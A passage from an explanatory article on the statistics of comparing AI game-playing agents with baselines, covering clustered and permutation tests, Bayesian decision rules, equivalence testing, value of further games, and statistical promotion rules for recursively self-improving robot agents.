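A better analysis accounts for the known structure. Suppose the agent played three games on each of the ten maps and won 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 of them, again 20 wins in total.

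A frequentist can use a clustered standard error, which depends on how far the agent's wins on each of the ten maps are from the average of 2. The squared deviations sum to 10, so the standard error of the win share is √10/30, or 0.105, instead of 0.086. The normal 95 percent interval widens from 0.50–0.84 to 0.46–0.87.

A permutation test does not assume a bell curve. If the players were equally strong on every map, each map's result would have been just as likely to be reversed, with 3–0 becoming 0–3. Keeping or reversing the result on each of the 10 maps gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The agent has 20 or more wins in 112 of them, so the one-sided p-value is 0.109. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) uses a related test for agents that play the board game Risk, shuffling the labels that record who won.

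A Bayesian uses a hierarchical model, in which each map has its own win rate drawn from a common distribution, and puts priors on that distribution's average and spread. For the match with ρ fixed at 0.3, using the effective number of games as a shortcut lowers the probability of superiority from 0.965 to about 0.92.

Bowyer and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated benchmarks whose questions came in groups. The ordinary and the clustered normal intervals both covered the true success rate too rarely in small samples. Only the hierarchical Bayesian interval had the right coverage at every sample size.

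As in the other simulations, the data matched the Bayesian method's own assumptions, which favours it. The priors also make the grouping severe, with ρ above 0.59 in half of the simulated cases, and the simulation did not include a permutation method. It is still a good reason to distrust clustered standard errors when there are only a few maps, because the variation between maps can then be estimated only roughly.

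Neither a p-value nor a posterior probability is reliable if the analyst treats correlated results as independent. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation (ρ) between questions from the same rule is about 0.9. Its thousands of questions therefore carry about as much information as 130 independent ones, and a test that treats every question as separate gives a p-value about three times too small. A Bayesian who multiplies one likelihood per question would be overconfident for the same reason.

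Each game in AgenticSTS can count as one observation if the claim is that this particular set of strategy guides helps this agent. But if the claim is that such guides help in general, the whole set counts as one observation, however many games the agent plays with it.

### One opponent, one pool of maps

The choice of maps affects both the estimate and its uncertainty. If the claim covers only the ten maps in the match, differences between them add no random variation, and with ρ = 0.3 the one-sided p-value from the bell curve is about 0.015. If the claim covers a larger pool from which the developer drew the ten maps at random, the p-value is 0.074. If the developer picked the maps by hand, no formula extends the result to the rest of the pool.

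Playing more games from the same starting positions doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of positions. In the TalkChess thread *non overlapping error bars*, a chess programmer ran two long matches between the same engines, each from a different half of a set of starting positions, and got results that seemed incompatible. Sven Schüle, another programmer, answered that the first half favoured one engine a little more. The error bars accounted only for chance in the games, not for which positions were used.

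Results also depend on the opponents. Some of the models in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study often returned empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. In a bluffing game, wins over these models raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points.

An agent's rank can change greatly from one game to another. In the Eurogame arena, Qwen3.8-Max with its better harness outranked 91.7 percent of its opponents in Carcassonne, the best result of any agent, but only 37.5 percent in Ark Nova.

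If ρ = 0.3 for a pool of maps, thirty games on a single map provide about as much evidence about the pool as three independent games, and a thousand provide less than four would. The same formula applies to games against a single opponent, but ρ is then unknown, because games against one opponent don't show how much opponents differ. A 20–10 score against one baseline therefore supports a claim about that baseline, but a claim about opponents in general needs games against several.

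## Choosing whether to adopt the agent or play more games

A developer who believes the agent is probably better may still have good reason to keep the baseline, for example if the agent costs three times as much to run, and one who doubts that it is better may adopt it anyway because switching costs nothing. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) uses Dennis Lindley's principle that any choice whose consequences depend on something unknown requires a probability distribution over the unknown and a measure of how good or bad each consequence would be.

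### Two fixed costs

Suppose that adopting an agent that is no better costs a, that failing to adopt a better one costs b, and that the size of the difference doesn't matter. If p is the probability of superiority, adopting has an expected cost of a(1 − p) and keeping the baseline has an expected cost of bp. Adopting is cheaper when

p > a / (a + b)

Lecture notes from Duke University derive the same rule for hypothesis tests in general. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should adopt the agent at any probability above 0.5. A threshold of 0.95 implies that a false adoption is 19 times as bad as a missed improvement. Likewise, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that treating every patient whose risk is 5 percent or more implies that an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

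Few developers who require a posterior probability of 0.95 realise that this threshold treats a false adoption as 19 times as bad as a miss, meaning a failure to adopt a better agent. After the 20–10 match, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.965 that the agent is better, which favours adoption unless a false adoption is more than 27 times as bad as a miss. The sceptical Beta(20, 20) prior gives 0.886, which lowers this limit to about 8. If half the prior probability is on exact equality, the limit is only about 1.1.

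### Costs that grow with the error

A fixed penalty for wrongly adopting an agent treats one that wins 49.9 percent of its games as just as bad a choice as one that wins 20 percent. Often the loss is the number of games lost. If the burden of switching is equivalent to lowering the win rate by s, adopting an agent with win rate θ gains θ − 0.5 − s per game. The expected gain is positive when the posterior mean of θ − 0.5 exceeds s.

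For the match, the agent's mean advantage is 15.6 percentage points with the uniform prior, 7.1 with Beta(20, 20), and 8.4 with the prior that puts a lump of probability on equality. Under that last prior, the probability that the agent is better is only 0.52, but a developer who needs a mean advantage of more than 5 points to justify switching should still adopt it. A developer who loses nothing by switching should adopt the agent even after a 16–14 score, which gives a 0.64 probability that it is better and a mean advantage of 3.1 points under the uniform prior.

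Some health economists defend this way of deciding. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* argues that the choice between two treatments should depend only on their mean net benefits, whether or not the difference is significant. *Decision curve analysis* adds that waiting for significance would delay useful methods, and that uncertainty should instead guide further research. For game-playing agents, *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* mostly scores a selection method by the average win rate lost through its choices, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal agents barely lowers the win rate.

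If switching carries no penalty, a developer who adopts whichever player is ahead will adopt 43 percent of agents that are exactly as strong as the baseline. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) simulates a related rule that software companies use to compare two versions of a product. The rule stops the test when the expected loss from choosing the version now ahead falls below a tolerance. It shipped about half of the new versions that had no effect, and it had the smallest overall loss only when shipping such a version carried almost no penalty. Any further penalty for shipping reversed the ranking. Having to maintain a longer prompt is such a penalty, so it belongs in s.

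With a flat prior, this rule can stop a match on very little evidence. If the tolerance is 2 percentage points, it stops when the agent wins its first two games, because the expected loss from adopting is then 1.6 points. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) found in simulations that the average loss matched the tolerance when the prior was accurate and exceeded it when the prior was wrong.

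### Setting error rates from the same costs

A frequentist can use costs too, but has to do so before play. Lakens (2019) quotes Jerzy Neyman's advice from 1957 that the significance level should depend on the circumstances of each problem. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, turn the advice into a calculation. The researcher names the smallest effect worth detecting and picks the threshold with the lowest expected cost of errors, which Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, writes as

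C₀(1 − P)α + C₁Pβ

Here C₀ is the loss from a false adoption, C₁ is the loss from a miss, P is the share of changes that are real improvements, α is the false-alarm rate, and β is the chance of missing an improvement of the stated size.

Suppose a real improvement means a 60 percent win rate, half of all changes are improvements, and both mistakes are equally bad. Over 30 games, the best rule is to adopt the agent if it wins at least 17, which makes α and β both about 29 percent. The usual one-sided threshold of 20 wins has an α of 5 percent and a β of 71 percent, so it leads to more mistakes overall. If the developer can run 150 games, requiring 83 wins lowers both error rates to about 11 percent. The best power for the test therefore also depends on how bad each mistake is and how much each game costs.

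The threshold of 20 wins minimizes expected loss only if a false adoption is between 2.7 and 4.1 times as bad as a miss. Over 1,000 games, the same 0.05 level requires 527 wins. An improved agent would win about 600, so a threshold of 527 is best only if a miss is more than 12,000 times as bad as a false adoption. Mudge and colleagues object to a universal 0.05 because the relative weight it implies for the two errors changes with the sample size, usually without anyone noticing.

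Aisbett doubts that researchers can supply the inputs. In the 30-game example with equal costs, lowering P from one half to one tenth raises the best threshold from 17 wins to 22. Aisbett suggests testing at several significance levels and tying a different action to each. A sponsor of research on dog diets might tell local vets about a diet if the result is significant at 0.05, recommend it on its website at 0.01 and manufacture it at 0.001. A developer could likewise run a longer test if the result is significant at 0.05 and replace the baseline only at 0.005.

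The Bayesian and frequentist rules can disagree on 20 wins in 30 even when both treat a false adoption as five times as bad as a miss. The Bayesian threshold is then 5/6, or 0.833, and a uniform prior gives a posterior probability of 0.965, so the developer adopts the agent. The frequentist calculation, with P at one half, requires 21 wins, so the developer keeps the baseline. The frequentist calculation assumes that half of all changes do nothing, whereas the uniform prior gives that possibility zero probability. A Bayesian who also assumed this, with θ either 0.5 or 0.6, would get a posterior probability of 0.80 and keep the baseline too.

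### The smallest worthwhile advantage

If switching is worth the trouble only above a win rate of 55 percent, it is more useful to compare θ with 0.55 than with 0.50. After the 20–10 match, the probability that θ exceeds 0.55 is 0.894 with the uniform prior and about 0.64 with the Beta(20, 20) prior.

The frequentist version is a minimum-effect test (Patra and Jha's term). For the match, the one-sided p-value against a win probability of 0.55 is 0.14, and the agent would have needed 22 wins to bring it below 0.05. The match is therefore marginal evidence that the agent has an advantage and weak evidence that the advantage is large enough to be worthwhile.

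### Showing that two agents are about equal

A developer may instead want to show that a cheaper version plays about as well as the old one. A non-significant difference doesn't show this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test needs a margin, chosen before play, within which a difference would not matter. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests. For a margin of 5 points, the first tests the hypothesis that the win rate is 45 percent or less, and the second that it is 55 percent or more. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5 percent level, the developer can claim equivalence. This amounts to checking that a 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

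No score over 30 games can establish that two agents are equivalent within a narrow margin. Even after a 15–15 tie, the exact 90 percent interval for θ runs from 0.34 to 0.66, so the tie supports only the claim that θ is within about 16 percentage points of one half. A Bayesian analysis doesn't establish equivalence either. With a uniform prior, the probability that θ lies between 0.45 and 0.55 is 0.43 after a tie.

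Lakens gives a formula for the sample size when the true difference is zero. For a head-to-head match with margin m, it becomes

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

The 1.645 sets each test's significance level at 5 percent. The 1.282 gives each test a 10 percent chance of failing, so both pass 80 percent of the time.

| Margin around 50 percent | Games needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 95 |
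| 10 points | 210 |
| 5 points | 860 |
| 2 points | 5,400 |
| 1 point | 21,000 |

When nothing else determines the margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the researcher's budget gives enough power to reject. Over 30 games that would be about 25 percentage points, so an agent that wins nearly three games in four would count as equivalent to its baseline. A developer with so few games should say that the match can't show whether the two are equivalent.

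Language-model developers often claim equivalence without such a test. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory, performs as well as the original. None of the claims came with a margin set in advance. In Singh's own experiment, two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.7 percent of them. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. But the formula gives each of the two tests a 20 percent chance of failing, so the real power is about 60 percent. Lakens's version of the formula gives about 3,800 problems for 80 percent power.

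### What another 30 games are worth

More games help a decision only if some possible result would change it. *Value of Information* (2017) defines the expected value of sample information as the reduction in expected loss from collecting a further data set. This value cannot exceed the expected value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning θ exactly.

Suppose a developer has the Beta(20, 20) prior and a switching cost of 5 points. After the 20–10 match, the posterior is Beta(40, 30), with a mean of 0.571, so adopting now has an expected gain of 2.1 points after subtracting the switching cost. If the agent wins w of another 30 games, the posterior mean will be (40 + w)/100. The decision reverses if this mean is below 0.55, which happens with 14 wins or fewer. The probability of 14 wins or fewer, averaged over the current posterior, is 21 percent.

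If the agent wins only 10 of the new games, for example, the mean drops to 0.50, and keeping the baseline saves the developer 5 points. The expected saving over all possible results is 0.49 points. Perfect knowledge of θ would be worth about 1.4 points, so 30 games provide roughly a third of the most that testing could provide.

Whether to play the second match depends on how many games the agent will play afterwards. A gain of 0.49 percentage points is about 5 extra wins per 1,000 later games. If a win is worth just enough to justify running one test game, the second match is worthwhile once the agent will play more than about 6,100 later games. It isn't worthwhile for a research agent that will play 200 more.

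The prior and the switching cost change the answer considerably. With a uniform prior and the same switching cost, the chance of a reversal is 5 percent and the extra games are worth only 0.1 points. With a Beta(20, 20) prior and no switching cost, only 9 wins or fewer would reverse the decision, and the chance of that is below 1 percent. In the second case, a developer should adopt the agent and stop testing, even though the two-sided p-value is 0.099.

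This calculation assumes the developer will act on the posterior mean after the second match. A developer who wants to control a frequentist error rate also needs a sequential design.

### A promotion rule for a robot agent

Yang and Xu (2026) had to automate such decisions in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*. A language model controls a simulated robot arm, and a second model repeatedly rewrites the rules and facts that the first one reads. When Yang and Xu ran the unchanged agent three times on 51 tasks, it passed 30, 30 and 31, but 20 of the tasks changed outcome between runs. On average, the outcome differed between two runs for about 26 percent of the tasks.

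The procedure tests a rewrite by running the old and new versions three times on each of 24 validation tasks, or 72 episodes per version. It adopts the new version if that version passes at least three more episodes than the old one and has no more unsafe episodes. An episode is unsafe if the arm or gripper touches the table.

The error rates follow from the 26 percent. If the rewrite has no effect, the difference in passes has a variance of 72 × 0.26, or 18.7, and a standard deviation of 4.3. A lead of three or more then occurs about 28 percent of the time, as Yang and Xu report. On the assumption that the variance stays the same, the bell curve gives the other rates. The last column shows a lead of nine, which a two-sided test at the 5 percent level would require:

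| True change in success rate | Chance of a lead of 3 or more | Chance of a lead of 9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 1% | under 0.1% |
| −5 points | 8% | 0.3% |
| None | 28% | 2.5% |
| +5 points | 60% | 13% |
| +10 points | 86% | 38% |

Yang and Xu chose a lenient rule on purpose. Promotion decides only which text the next round starts from, and they base their claims on separate tasks that the procedure doesn't use. Promoting a useless rewrite therefore does little harm, while the stricter rule would discard most improvements of 5 or 10 points. But the chance of a mistake grows with each round. Over four rounds of useless rewrites, the chance of at least one lead of three or more is 73 percent. For changes to the instructions that guide the rewriting, which affect every later round, Yang and Xu also require a 90 percent interval for the gain to lie above zero.

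Under the safety condition, one extra episode with table contact blocks promotion, however large the gain. But 72 episodes are too few to detect rare accidents reliably. A new version that touches the table in 1 percent of episodes has a 49 percent chance of showing no contact at all. On the unseen tasks, all seven unsafe episodes came from improved versions of the agent.

Other researchers limit errors over a whole series of promotions. *SGM* (2025) assigns an error level to each attempt and counts adopting a change with no effect as a mistake. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the expected share of accepted changes that lose more than a stated tolerance. In its experiments, 45.6 percent of the changes accepted by a rule that took any change with a higher score did not improve on what they replaced, compared with 2.8 percent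 under the
paper's method. That method also ended with higher scores than stricter statistical rules, which reject more of the useful changes.
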